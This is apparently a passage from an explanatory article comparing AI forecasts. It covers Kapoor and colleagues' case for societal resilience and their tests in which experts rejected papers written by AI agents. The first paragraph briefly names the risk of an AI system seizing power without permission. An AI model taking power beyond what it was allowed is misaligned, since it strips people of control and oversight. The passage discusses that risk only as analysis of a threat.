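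Slow institutions would delay a gradual loss of human influence, because firms and governments have to reorganise before they can hand over their work to AI. They offer much less protection against a computer attack or a system that seizes power without permission. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want society to become more resilient rather than rely only on well-behaved models.

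Kapoor and colleagues reject part of the premise where AI research is concerned. They take the automation of AI research seriously but see "a growing chasm" between agents' results on tasks that a program can check and their results on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote. This is compatible with METR's doubling, since agents can save researchers a great deal of time without being able to produce a good paper alone, but it is harder to reconcile with a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models and harnesses. If agents still fail late in 2027, the AI Futures Project's forecast will be hard to defend, but if they start to succeed, the case for slower change will depend almost entirely on institutions.
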